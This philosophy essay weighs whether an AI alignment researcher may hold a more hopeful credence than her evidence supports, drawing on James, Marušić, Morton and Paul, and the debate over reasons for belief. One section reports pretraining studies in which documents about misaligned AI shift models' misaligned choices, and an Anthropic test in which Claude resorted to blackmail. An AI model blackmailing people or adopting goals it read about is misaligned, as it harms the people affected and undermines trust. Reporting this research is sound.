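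James's best reply is that this evidence may not settle the central question in time. Anthropic concedes that fully aligning highly intelligent models is an unsolved problem, and that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. The decisive evidence would be how today's methods perform on systems whose work people cannot check, and it may not be available until those systems exist. Someone who has to act before then is in much the same position as someone facing a question that evidence cannot answer.

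The reply shows that she cannot wait for proof, but not that her evidence leaves her credence open until then. Evidence well short of proof can support a specific credence, such as 0.2, and that is then the credence she should have. Her evidence may be too vague for that and support only a range, say from 0.1 to 0.4. James could then allow her to choose 0.4 because of her hopes, but not 0.6.

James defends the right to believe "at our own risk", but, according to the Princeton notes, he never really considers beliefs on which other people's well-being depends. The notes give the example of a revolutionary leader who can succeed only if he believes he will, and whose failure would be dreadful for his followers as well as for him. Clifford would forbid the belief. According to the notes, James gives no clear verdict, though his words could support allowing it. A researcher who advises on whether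 to release a model resembles the leader, because her overconfidence endangers people who did not choose the risk.

### Credences that match the chances they produce

The argument from self-fulfilling belief is more promising, because the tractability of alignment depends partly on what people do. James says it would be "an insane logic" to condemn faith that runs ahead of the evidence when the faith helps create the fact. In his everyday example of friendship, a person who assumes that someone likes him will be open and trusting, and so may come to be liked. If he holds back until he has proof, he will probably never get it.

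Much depends on how large the effect is. Suppose that a person's chance of success rises with her credence *c* according to the formula

chance = 0.18 + 0.10*c*.

At a credence of 0 her chance is 0.18, and at a credence of 1 it is 0.28. A credence is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from holding it. Then *c* = 0.18 + 0.10*c*, so 0.90*c* = 0.18, and the only self-consistent credence is 0.2. If her credence is 0.6, her chance is 0.24, so her credence is too high by 0.36. If she notices this and lowers her credence to 0.24, her chance falls to 0.204. If she corrects herself again, it falls to 0.2004. If she keeps correcting herself, her credence approaches 0.2.

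Her optimism still did some good, because it raised the chance from 0.20 to 0.24. A pragmatist can count that increase as a reason to believe the chance is 0.6. But believing this did not make it true, and she would have to ignore what she knows about the belief's effects to keep it.

Now suppose that her chance of success is 0.6 if her credence is above one half, and 0.2 otherwise. Credences of 0.2 and 0.6 are then both self-consistent, because each results in a chance equal to it. A climber whose nerve either holds or fails could be in this position. He would be right about his chances with either credence, but three times as likely to survive with the higher one. James's argument has some force here, because the climber can benefit from confidence without misjudging the odds.

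The opening supports a credence of only 0.6, whereas James's climber feels sure of himself. If his chance of success was 0.6, certainty would make him badly overconfident. Accuracy alone doesn't recommend the higher credence either. By the squared measure introduced earlier, the expected inaccuracy of a credence that matches the chance *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.24 at 0.6. A climber who cared only about minimizing expected inaccuracy would choose 0.2, so the climber prefers 0.6 because he wants to live.

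### Velleman on being right either way

This raises a problem for the climber while he doubts himself, because his chance is then 0.2 and he has no evidence of anything better. He would have evidence for 0.6 only after he had adopted that estimate. The philosopher J. David Velleman discussed beliefs of this kind in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), a paper about how people know what they are going to do.

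In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Richard Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between two ways the future can be open. It is causally open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world do not settle what will happen. It is epistemically open if there is no one way that someone must describe it to be correct. Suppose a diner says "I'll have the soup" and then orders soup because she said so. She would have been equally correct if she had said "I'll have the salad", even if physics had already determined her order.

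Velleman treats intentions as beliefs of this sort. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, he thinks an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfillment. The person must also have the expectation because she wants it fulfilled. An insomniac may keep himself awake by expecting to lie awake, but he doesn't intend to lie awake, because he doesn't want to.

On this view, the usual duty to follow the evidence matters little when a person decides what she will do next, because the duty exists to keep her from believing falsehoods and she will avoid falsehood whichever answer she gives. If the same reasoning applies to the climber, he may choose to believe that his chance of success is 0.6 rather than 0.2, since he will be right in either case.

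Unlike the diner's belief, the climber's does not guarantee its own truth. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, reserves the term "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, and notes that James uses a wider class. A tennis player who is only slightly outmatched might win because she believes she will. Against a much stronger opponent, the same belief would improve her play, but she would still lose. In the example above, the climber's confidence guarantees only that his chance of success is 0.6, so he may be right about the odds and still fall.

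Antill also rejects the argument that people may believe whatever benefits them if they would be right either way. He separates the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. If someone knows that either answer would turn out correct if she believed it, she knows that she will acquire a true belief, but she has learned nothing about which answer is true. She cannot settle that by considering which belief is more useful, because a belief's usefulness does not bear on whether it is true.

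In his own solution, Antill distinguishes pragmatic reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief, from optimistic reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. When a belief is fully self-fulfilling, the believer controls whether it is true and can settle the matter by deciding what will happen. Antill concludes that she ought to believe whatever would be best if true, and that failing to do so is an epistemic fault. This requirement is stronger than James's permission to believe, but it applies only where she has that control.

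A later paper, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, doubts that this freedom comes from a release from the ordinary constraints on belief. It prefers an explanation based on ignorance, on which people seem free while deliberating partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. If that is right, the climber should not assume that his evidence supports 0.2, because he does not yet know whether his nerve will hold. This helps him less if he has frozen on every ledge so far. (Whether he may set such a record aside is much the same question as whether a smoker who has often relapsed may believe that he will quit.)

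Velleman's account is about a person's own actions. A researcher can make "I will work on alignment for the next five years" true by deciding it, at least if nothing prevents her. She cannot do this with "Researchers will solve alignment in time," because that depends on the combined results of many people's work and on how difficult the problem is.

### One researcher among many

The formula above would give one researcher far too much influence. In the earlier example, raising the researcher's credence from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the field's chance of success only from 0.200 to 0.201. The formula that fits those numbers is 0.1995 + 0.0025*c*, where *c* is the researcher's credence. The only credence that equals the chance the formula gives is again 0.2.

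It would not help her much either if the field's chance of success depended on whether enough researchers were confident. Suppose there are 1,001 researchers, and the chance of solving alignment is 0.6 if more than half of them are confident and 0.2 otherwise. Her confidence makes a difference only if the other 1,000 split exactly evenly. Even if each of them independently has a 50 percent chance of being confident, the probability of an exact split is about 2.5 percent. Her confidence then raises the field's chance from about 0.395 to 0.405, so a credence of roughly 0.4 is accurate whether or not she is confident. If each of the others has only a 40 percent chance of being confident, the probability of an even split is less than one in ten billion, and she should expect the field's chance to stay at 0.2.

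James's example of collective faith has this structure. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he moves first. If all the passengers believed that everyone would rise together, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. Either expectation is correct if all the passengers hold it. But a passenger who gains this faith alone and stands up will probably be shot. He needs evidence that the others will join him, such as a signal they can all see.

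People with large audiences have more influence over a group's confidence. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He may have this influence in mind. His description makes sense if he means that the belief is false now but would make doom more likely if it spread. Otherwise it sounds contradictory, because a belief that has fulfilled itself is true. Even on the first reading, a doom that depended on what people believed would not be inevitable. His warning also doesn't apply to someone with a credence of 0.2 in success, who thinks success is quite possible.

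A researcher is more like the climber when the result depends mostly on her. For example, she might lead a team of three that will break up before finishing its experiment unless she believes in it. James's argument may then justify her confidence that the team will finish. She can have that confidence and still give the success of alignment as a whole a credence of 0.2.

### Stories about misaligned AI

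Some people fear that pessimism about AI could also fulfill itself through training data. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many stories and forecasts about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict such text may become more likely to adopt the bad goals it describes.

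Critics later raised the same worry about a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, and urged the group not to write about such outcomes. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" and that a model's later training influences its behavior much more than the text it first learns from. It adds that if bad stories do make models worse, developers could remove them or add good ones.

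Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch. Their four main models each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus AI-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

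The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
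| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

What a model read about AI clearly affected its answers. Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while extra bad examples had a small effect that did not. The models then went through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Afterward, with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Contrary to the prophecy, the model that had read extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. But bad examples introduced late in training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

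These were small models answering two-option questions, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run of each. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI gave one copy 230,000 of the good documents and another the same number of bad ones, then trained both to reason. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On more realistic tests of conversation, the differences were inconsistent, and on one benchmark the copy given the bad documents behaved better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a copy given neither set.

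Anthropic had more success with different material. It combined documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow with stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate test on a smaller model, versions that started out better aligned than others remained so throughout further training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes the company as saying it believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The blackmail experiment supports that explanation only indirectly, because positive stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

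The effect of such documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used 190 million tokens of documents to teach a model a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

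Whatever their final size, these effects come from published text, so a belief contributes to them only if it leads someone to write. A researcher who privately thinks alignment is hopeless adds nothing to the training data, while an optimist may add a good deal by writing a novel about an AI takeover. AI models wrote the documents that Tice and colleagues used, so the results did not depend on any author's pessimism. Those documents also described how AI systems behave, not how likely researchers are to succeed.

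Even a pessimist who publishes adds very little to the training data. The bad examples in the study came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of training, and a 10,000-token essay is 1/500,000 of that. If she is still worried, she can keep her credence and ask developers to leave her essay out of their training data.

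## The smoker who resolves to quit: predicting one's own success at something hard

The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks people can sometimes rationally believe that they will succeed at something hard despite evidence that they will probably fail. His paper *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) starts with someone who has just resolved to give up smoking. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family she won't smoke anymore and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But she has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often eight to ten. This is her first, and she has no special incentive or unusual willpower to set her apart from them.

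Her doctor, who knows all this, should think she will probably smoke again. The smoker has the same evidence, so it seems she should think so too. But then she can't sincerely tell her family that she has stopped, and her decision looks half-hearted. Marušić sees a conflict between two plausible principles. One is that we shouldn't believe a claim when the evidence makes it likely to be false. The other is that a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out.

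"Likely" has a weak sense here. Marušić thinks that if a train has a 66 percent chance of being on time, believing outright that it will be goes against the evidence. The problem therefore also arises for people whose chances are fairly good, such as couples who know the divorce rate when they promise to stay together for life.

### Deciding and predicting

Marušić argues that the smoker cannot avoid the problem by resolving only to try, because she will succeed if she keeps trying. A resolution to keep trying is therefore just as likely to fail as a resolution to quit. If she resolves to try only for a while, she has not committed herself to much.

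Marušić himself argues that the smoker can answer the question "Will I smoke again?" in two ways. She can predict what she will do, in which case she should follow the evidence, or decide what to do, in which case she should consider her reasons for quitting, such as her health. When an action is up to her, he thinks she should decide, and she may then believe that she will do what she has good reason to do. In his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he argues that a person who treats her future conduct as merely something to predict is in bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a kind of self-deception about one's freedom.

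On Marušić's definition, an action is up to someone if she can fail at it only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this condition, however hard it is, but getting into Yale Law School does not, because an applicant can do her best and still lose out to stronger candidates.

Marušić calls his view pragmatist, but it is narrower than the pragmatism defined earlier. The smoker normally believes she will quit because quitting would be good for her, not because believing it would be. In this respect her reasons resemble those Antill calls optimistic. The view also doesn't support James's defense of religious faith, since nobody can make it true that God exists.

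### Objections to the practical view

The most obvious objection is that the smoker can easily infer from the statistics that she will probably fail, so if she also believes that she will succeed, her beliefs conflict. Marušić answers that she should not draw the inference, and that she must give up some self-knowledge to remain able to resolve to quit. He applies this even to Saint Peter, who insisted that he would not deny knowing Christ even though Christ had foretold it. Marušić thinks Peter was right to reject the prediction, though he concedes that some readers will take this as a reason to reject his view.

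Planning raises another difficulty. Suppose the smoker has a 10 percent chance of quitting by willpower alone, and a $500 course would raise it to 30 percent. If she believes she will quit anyway, she will think the course only makes quitting easier, and she may decide to save her money. She has a much stronger reason to pay if she thinks she will probably fail without it. Marušić says that evidence of difficulty should influence whether she resolves to quit and how she goes about it. In the book, he also grants that choosing some precautions requires her to look at herself as an observer would. That seems right, but it means she has to predict whether she will succeed when she plans, and refuse to predict it when she resolves.

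Some evidentialists reply that a serious decision doesn't require believing that one will succeed. On their view, the smoker can hope to quit, and that hope can motivate her to throw away her cigarettes. Marušić objects that someone who expects to fail should hedge, and that acting as if she were going to succeed would be irrational. But many of her preparations make sense even if she will probably fail. Moving the reservation takes little effort and keeps her away from other smokers for an evening. She can also tell her family truthfully that she has decided to quit and that it will be hard. The evidentialists' reply therefore accounts for most of what makes her decision serious, though perhaps not for a flat promise never to smoke again.

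### How much evidence of failure to require

Morton and Paul (2019) argue in *Grit* that people often give up on difficult, long-term goals because they lose confidence, even when they have enough willpower to continue. They cite an experiment on a spatial reasoning test on which men usually outscore women. The gap disappeared when participants had to answer every question and so could not skip any for lack of confidence.

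Morton and Paul doubt that Marušić's view covers most cases that call for perseverance. A student starting a doctorate does not know whether continued effort will be enough, so she does not know whether finishing is up to her. They think she can still commit herself sincerely, and that she need only believe success is possible. If she turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country to live on a small stipend, she is plainly committed, even if she is unsure she will succeed.

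In Morton and Paul's own account, the student's reasons for believing that she will finish all come from evidence. Practical concerns affect only how strong new evidence must be before she changes her mind. Morton and Paul assume permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one reasonable conclusion. Epistemic aims such as accuracy rule out some policies for responding to evidence. If several remain, she may use one that protects her from giving up too soon. Once she commits to a goal, she should therefore require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before revising her expectations.

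For example, suppose a student begins with an even chance of finishing, and each bad result is twice as likely if she will fail as if she will finish. Her chance falls to one in three after one bad result, one in 17 after four and one in 65 after six. If an observer concludes that she will fail when her chance drops below 10 percent, he does so after the fourth bad result. If the student waits until it drops below 2 percent, she reaches that conclusion after the sixth. She takes every result into account, but needs more of them than the observer does.

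Her perseverance would become stubbornness if no result could make her stop. Morton and Paul also expect her to learn from setbacks even before those setbacks change her overall expectation, for instance by working differently after a poor grade. And she cannot use the higher threshold to reinterpret evidence she already had. For example, an adult who has tried many times but never run a mile in under ten minutes cannot make it reasonable to expect a world-class running career by committing himself to one.

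The right threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. A student from a poor family who stays in a course and fails it might lose his funding and have to leave college. Morton and Paul think he may do better to remain sensitive to early signs of trouble, although a richer student in the same course might reasonably persist.

### The gambler and the graduate student

In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) objects that commitment cannot justify this resilience. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Even if their odds are similar, persistence seems rational for the student and foolish for the gambler. Marušić thinks this is because the student's efforts help determine whether she succeeds, while the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot.

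Morton and Paul have a good answer if the gambler knows the machine's odds, because his evidence then rules out a more hopeful interpretation. Another of Marušić's objections is harder to answer. Because the higher threshold applies only to new evidence, their view allows more resilience to a person who hardly looked into her prospects beforehand than to one who studied them carefully.

This limits how much the account helps the alignment researcher whose evidence supports a credence of 0.2. She has already weighed that evidence, so committing herself to the field does not justify raising her credence to 0.6. At most, she may respond more slowly to later bad news. Even that depends on how she thinks about her prospects, because Morton and Paul develop their account mainly for outright beliefs. If she tracks a precise credence, each bad result should lower it a little, as in the student's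 case. She can still make a practical decision about how low it must fall before she leaves the field.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set itself the difficult goal of working out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said the company was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence.

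News Radar's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), says that success was not guaranteed but that the team believed a focused effort could solve the core technical challenges. Leike was enthusiastic about the resources, calling them "probably more than humanity has spent on alignment research in total so far" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

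If OpenAI had promised to solve the problem, Marušić's condition would have required the company to believe it would succeed. A goal announced with a warning that the effort might fail is easier to defend. Such a goal satisfies Morton and Paul's condition as long as the people who adopt it think success is possible.

The computing power was a separate commitment that OpenAI could control. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to 20 percent, and that its computing power came through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had made clear how to calculate the figure, so it might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it.

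If these accounts are right, OpenAI failed at the part of the pledge that was most clearly up to it. Marušić's view would have allowed its leaders to believe that they would provide the computing power if they had good reason to and had firmly decided to, even though companies may often abandon such commitments. But it is hard to decide firmly on an amount that nobody has defined. An outsider had good reason to predict whether OpenAI would keep the pledge from the record of similar corporate promises.

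The four years end in July 2027, and Leike himself grants that the problem is still open. The team no longer exists, but the plan to automate the research continues, and the AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested already do the part of the research that is easy to measure.

Leike's career fits Morton and Paul's description of perseverance fairly well, since he kept the goal after a serious setback and pursued it at Anthropic. But he does not need a raised threshold to justify his present optimism, because he bases it on improved audit results, which an impartial observer can also assess.

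### How much of the result is up to anyone

Solving alignment in time is more like getting into Yale Law School than quitting smoking, because a laboratory can try as hard as possible and still fail if the problem is too difficult or a rival builds a dangerous system first. Marušić lets people set some possibilities aside. A bride can promise a lifelong marriage even though her husband might leave her, because everyone at the wedding understands that the promise does not cover that. But a laboratory that set aside the difficulty of the problem and the conduct of its rivals would be ignoring two of the main ways it could fail.

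Suppose the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of keeping up its effort for four years. If it does, the effort has a 50 percent chance of producing a solution, and if it produces one, there is an 80 percent chance that no rival will have built a dangerous system first. If success requires all three, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. Marušić might allow the laboratory's leaders to treat their own perseverance as settled, which would raise the figure to 0.4. They would still have to predict whether their effort will produce a solution and whether a rival will build a dangerous system first.

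A single researcher can settle far less. On Marušić's view, she may believe that she will stay in the field even if many of her colleagues leave, but she has too little influence for that belief to noticeably change her credence that the field will succeed.

A whole generation has more control than any one of its members, because it includes all the competing developers. If all developers agreed to slow down, researchers would have more time, and finishing in time would depend less on luck. But no single person or company can make that decision for everyone, and the problem might still be too hard for a generation that tried as hard as it could.

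Morton and Paul's account applies more widely, because it does not require success to be up to the person who perseveres. A researcher can be discouraged by news about the whole field, and she may have reason to guard against giving up too soon. But they find room for a higher threshold mainly where the goal is distant and its timing flexible, and a four-year deadline is neither distant nor flexible. Their point about harmful failure also applies when the harm would fall on other people. If an audit suggests that a model is deceptive, the researcher should immediately become more worried about that model, even if it would take years of such results to make her leave the field.

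## The prize for believing: whether benefits are the right kind of reason

Marušić's smoker believes that she will quit because quitting would be good for her. To test whether a belief's usefulness can justify it, philosophers prefer cases in which holding the belief doesn't help make it true. Suppose a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if she comes to believe that Napoleon is still alive, and a reliable brain scan will check whether she does. In other versions, an evil demon will torture her family unless she believes it. The money is clearly a reason for something, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a reason for the belief.

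Many hold that the benefit of having a belief is a reason to get oneself to believe, perhaps by hiring a hypnotist, but no reason at all for the belief itself. They call it a reason of the wrong kind. The phrase comes from the theory of value, where some philosophers define an admirable person as someone there is reason to admire. A demon who punishes everyone who fails to admire him would then count as admirable, so the definition has to exclude reasons like his threat. But as the pragmatist Andrew Reisner points out, someone can accept the distinction between right and wrong kinds of reason for that purpose and still hold that the threat is a genuine reason for admiring him. Calling a benefit the wrong kind of reason therefore does not by itself show that it is no reason for belief.

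### Kelly on what a belief rests on

*The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (Kelly 2002) describes one harmless way in which benefits can affect what it is rational to believe. Someone who stands to win a prize for believing that the lights are on in his office can go and turn them on. A parent kept awake by worry can phone to check that a child has arrived safely. In both cases, wanting the belief leads the person to get evidence, and the belief then rests on that evidence.

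Kelly denies that the benefit of holding a belief can make the belief rational. He says it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief, just as it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally. He argues that a reason for a belief must be something the belief could be based on. Under his test, a belief was not based on a consideration if the person would keep the belief after recognizing that the consideration no longer held.

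Kelly applies the test to Blaise Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is the best bet. In his example, an agnostic accepts the argument and immerses herself in religious life until she is convinced. A despot then seizes power and persecutes believers, so believing is no longer to her advantage. She will typically go on believing, even if she sets out to persuade herself out of it. Kelly concludes that her belief was never based on its benefits.

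In "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality" (2003), Kelly also argues against the idea that evidence matters only because true beliefs help people get what they want. Someone who overhears the ending of a film she wants to see has good reason to believe what she heard, even though she would much rather have no belief about how it ends.

### Hieronymi and Shah on the question a belief answers

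Pamela Hieronymi begins "The Wrong Kind of Reason" (2005) with the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Someone who believes that Napoleon is alive has settled the question of whether he is alive. The million dollars bears on a different question, whether it would be good to have this belief. Someone could be sure that it would be good and still think that Napoleon died in 1821.

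Nishi Shah's "A New Argument for Evidentialism" (2006) starts from a feature of deliberation called transparency. Someone who asks herself whether to believe that it is raining turns immediately to whether it is raining, and looks out of the window. Shah adds the condition, set out in Rinard's *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), that a consideration is a reason to do something only if it can lead a person directly to do it, as a premise in deliberation does. Only evidence can settle whether it is raining, so only evidence can lead directly to the belief. A prize for believing can lead at most to a plan for acquiring the belief.

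Shah thinks the concept of a reason for belief excludes the benefits of believing. *An Application of the Erotetic View* (Logins 2022) quotes Shah's example of a husband who would feel better if he believed his wife was faithful. The husband offers this as a reason to believe it, not merely as a reason to want to believe it. Shah finds that unintelligible and doubts that such a man has mastered the concept.

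### Rinard's wool socks

Rinard, a pragmatist, replies that these conditions would rule out ordinary practical reasons as well. A woman going snowshoeing knows that wool socks will keep her feet warmer than cotton ones, which is surely a reason to wear them. But the thought leads her to wear them only indirectly, by getting her to open a drawer, find the socks and put them on. When her feet later get too hot, she keeps wearing the socks until she can sit down, take off her snowshoes and change, so by Kelly's test warmth was never her basis for wearing them.

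An evidentialist could answer that her reason was really for the act of putting on the socks. But Rinard points out that warmth leads to that act only through an intention. If evidentialists revise the condition to allow for this step, evidence will not meet it, because on their own view evidence produces belief without any intention to believe.

Those who deny that benefits can be reasons for belief could fall back on the claim that practical reasons apply only to intentions. Rinard responds with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a woman will receive an enormous sum if today she intends to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she then drinks it. Since she knows she will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, she cannot form the intention just by thinking about the money. The benefits of having an intention, like those of having a belief, do not directly lead a person to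 form it.

An older argument for evidentialism relied on the claims that nobody can believe at will and that people can have reasons only for what they can do. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, replies that no sense of "can" makes the argument work. If "can" means "can do at will", there are no reasons for belief, not even evidential ones. If it means "is psychologically able to", someone too stubborn to respond to evidence has no reason to respond to it.

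These replies show that a consideration can be a reason for a belief even if nobody can adopt the belief directly in response to it. They are less effective against Hieronymi, because believing settles a question of fact and wearing socks does not. But a pragmatist can accept her description of belief and still ask why only considerations that bear on the truth of a claim should count as reasons for believing it.

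Stephanie Leary compares two cases in "In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief" (2017). Exercise would make Joseph happier, which is a reason for him to exercise. Believing in God would make Mary happier, and Leary asks why that is not a reason for her to believe. Answering that beliefs are correct only when they are true does not help much, since Leary can ask why correctness should be the only source of reasons. Miriam McCormick argues in *Believing Against the Evidence* (2015) that beliefs, like actions, are products of agency, and that people should ultimately assess both by the same standards.

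Rinard goes further and defends equal treatment for belief and action, so if wearing a raincoat is rational whenever it has the best expected results, believing something is too. On this view, evidence is never a reason for a belief simply because it is evidence. People should usually follow it because doing so is usually in their interest. Rinard would have to say that the woman who overhears the film's ending has no reason to believe what she heard unless the belief would do some good. Many readers will think she obviously has a reason to believe it even if the belief would do no good.

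### Two offers of a thousand dollars

Selim Berker (2018) takes a different approach in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*. Suppose he offers someone $1,000 to believe that his office contains an odd number of books, and another $1,000 to disbelieve it. If the offers are reasons for belief, she may believe or disbelieve it, but she should not suspend judgment, because that would earn her nothing. By contrast, if she has equally strong evidence on both sides, she must suspend judgment.

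Berker explains this contrast by arguing that the offers are reasons for an action, namely getting oneself to believe something. When reasons for action are equally strong, they generally leave a person free to choose, as when two restaurants are equally good.

A pragmatist who accepts both evidential and practical reasons for belief has to say how they combine, and simple addition gives the wrong result. Suppose the evidence counts 5 in favor of believing and 5 in favor of disbelieving, and nobody has offered any money. Both options beat suspending judgment, which has 0, so addition would permit either one, even though evidence this balanced requires suspending judgment. The pragmatist can add a special rule for balanced evidence, but will then need others for cases where money favors one side or both. Berker admits that he cannot rule out every formula, but he argues that any formula with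 plausible results will be so contrived that his own explanation is better.

Reisner had proposed one such formula in 2008. Roughly, practical reasons count only once they reach a certain strength, and then they displace the evidence. This fits the intuition that a demon's threat to torture someone's family is a reason to believe almost anything, while a ten-dollar prize is not. But it is hard to say where the threshold lies or why there should be one.

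Rinard's view has less trouble here, because it has only one kind of reason. Suppose that a true belief about the books is worth 1 unit to someone and a false one costs her 2. With balanced evidence, believing and disbelieving each have an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, so she does better to suspend judgment. If she can also win a prize worth 10 units for either belief, each has an expected value of 9.5, and she may choose either. The same rule therefore produces both patterns, but only if the truth about the books matters to the believer, so the problem of the film returns. Berker also rejects views of this sort.

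### What ordinary people think

Logins describes the dispute as a stalemate in which each side claims support from ordinary judgments about cases. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) studied such judgments in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*. In their first study, 839 adults in the United States each read one of six stories in which the evidence supported one belief and a moral consideration favored another.

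The participants first said what probability an advanced AI would give to the hopeful outcome if it had all the main character's information. They then marked the range of estimates that would be consistent with the character's evidence, and finally said what the character ought to believe. The averages, and the share of participants who recommended a belief more hopeful than their own marked range allowed, were as follows:

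| Hopeful belief | Most accurate | Ought to believe | Beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A woman's husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| An approaching Black man is not dangerous | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A badly behaved new pupil will behave well | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| A friend is innocent of possessing cocaine | 39% | 44% | 9% |
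| An approaching woman is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% | 8% |

Overall, the recommended belief was 10 points more hopeful than the accurate one (41 percent against 31), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Just over half of participants recommended some extra optimism, but only 17 percent recommended a belief they considered inconsistent with the evidence.

That minority was largest in the marriage and cancer stories, where optimism might improve the outcome, so some participants may have treated the belief's effects as evidence. That explanation doesn't apply to the story about the friend, because believing in his innocence cannot change whose cocaine it was. The difference in that story was still statistically significant, but it was only 5 points.

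In the second study, 1,021 people evaluated beliefs that two characters had already formed from the same information. One character had a moral reason to be optimistic, such as loyalty to a friend, and the other merely preferred the optimistic belief. When both were optimistic, participants rated the first character's belief as more justified and permissible (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). When both followed the evidence, participants rated the first character's belief slightly lower (5.04 against 5.30). This reversal was small and accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

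Participants might have assumed that the closer character knew something extra, so for the third study the researchers used only the marriage story and excluded everyone who thought the husband and his friend had noticeably different evidence. The remaining 142 of 233 participants put the chance of divorce at nearly 60 percent. Yet those who read that the husband saw no chance of divorce rated his belief as more justified than did those who read that he put the chance at 70 percent (5.24 against 4.05, or about 0.7 standard deviations).

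People seem to judge themselves similarly. In a later paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) report that people feel justified in holding some morally desirable beliefs that they think they lack evidence for.

The results count against Shah's claim about the concept of a reason for belief. If citing a belief's benefits in its favor were unintelligible, we would not expect so many people to find it natural to take them into account. But "ought to believe" is ambiguous. A participant who thinks the newlywed would do well to be hopeful could answer 68 percent and still agree with Berker that this is advice about managing his mind. The second and third studies are harder to explain this way because participants judged whether a belief already formed was justified, although "justified" can also mean "excusable".

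A survey can't show that the participants are right. Many people also wrongly think that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. In PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, Cusimano cautions that the first set of studies shows only that people think it would be right to reason in this way, not that they do. The results also don't support the woman with the million-dollar offer, because none of the stories contained a prize and participants gave a mere preference less weight than a moral reason.

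### The extra work as a reason for 0.6

The alignment researcher whose evidence supports 0.2 has a moral consideration on her side, because her extra work might help prevent a catastrophe. Her case differs from the billionaire's prize in two other ways. Nobody is paying her to believe, since the work comes from the belief itself, and the work serves the outcome she would believe in.

The first difference does not make the benefit the right kind of reason. Suppose she would also work a quarter more if she believed her dead grandfather was watching over her. That benefit would come from the belief itself too, but would have no bearing on whether he is watching.

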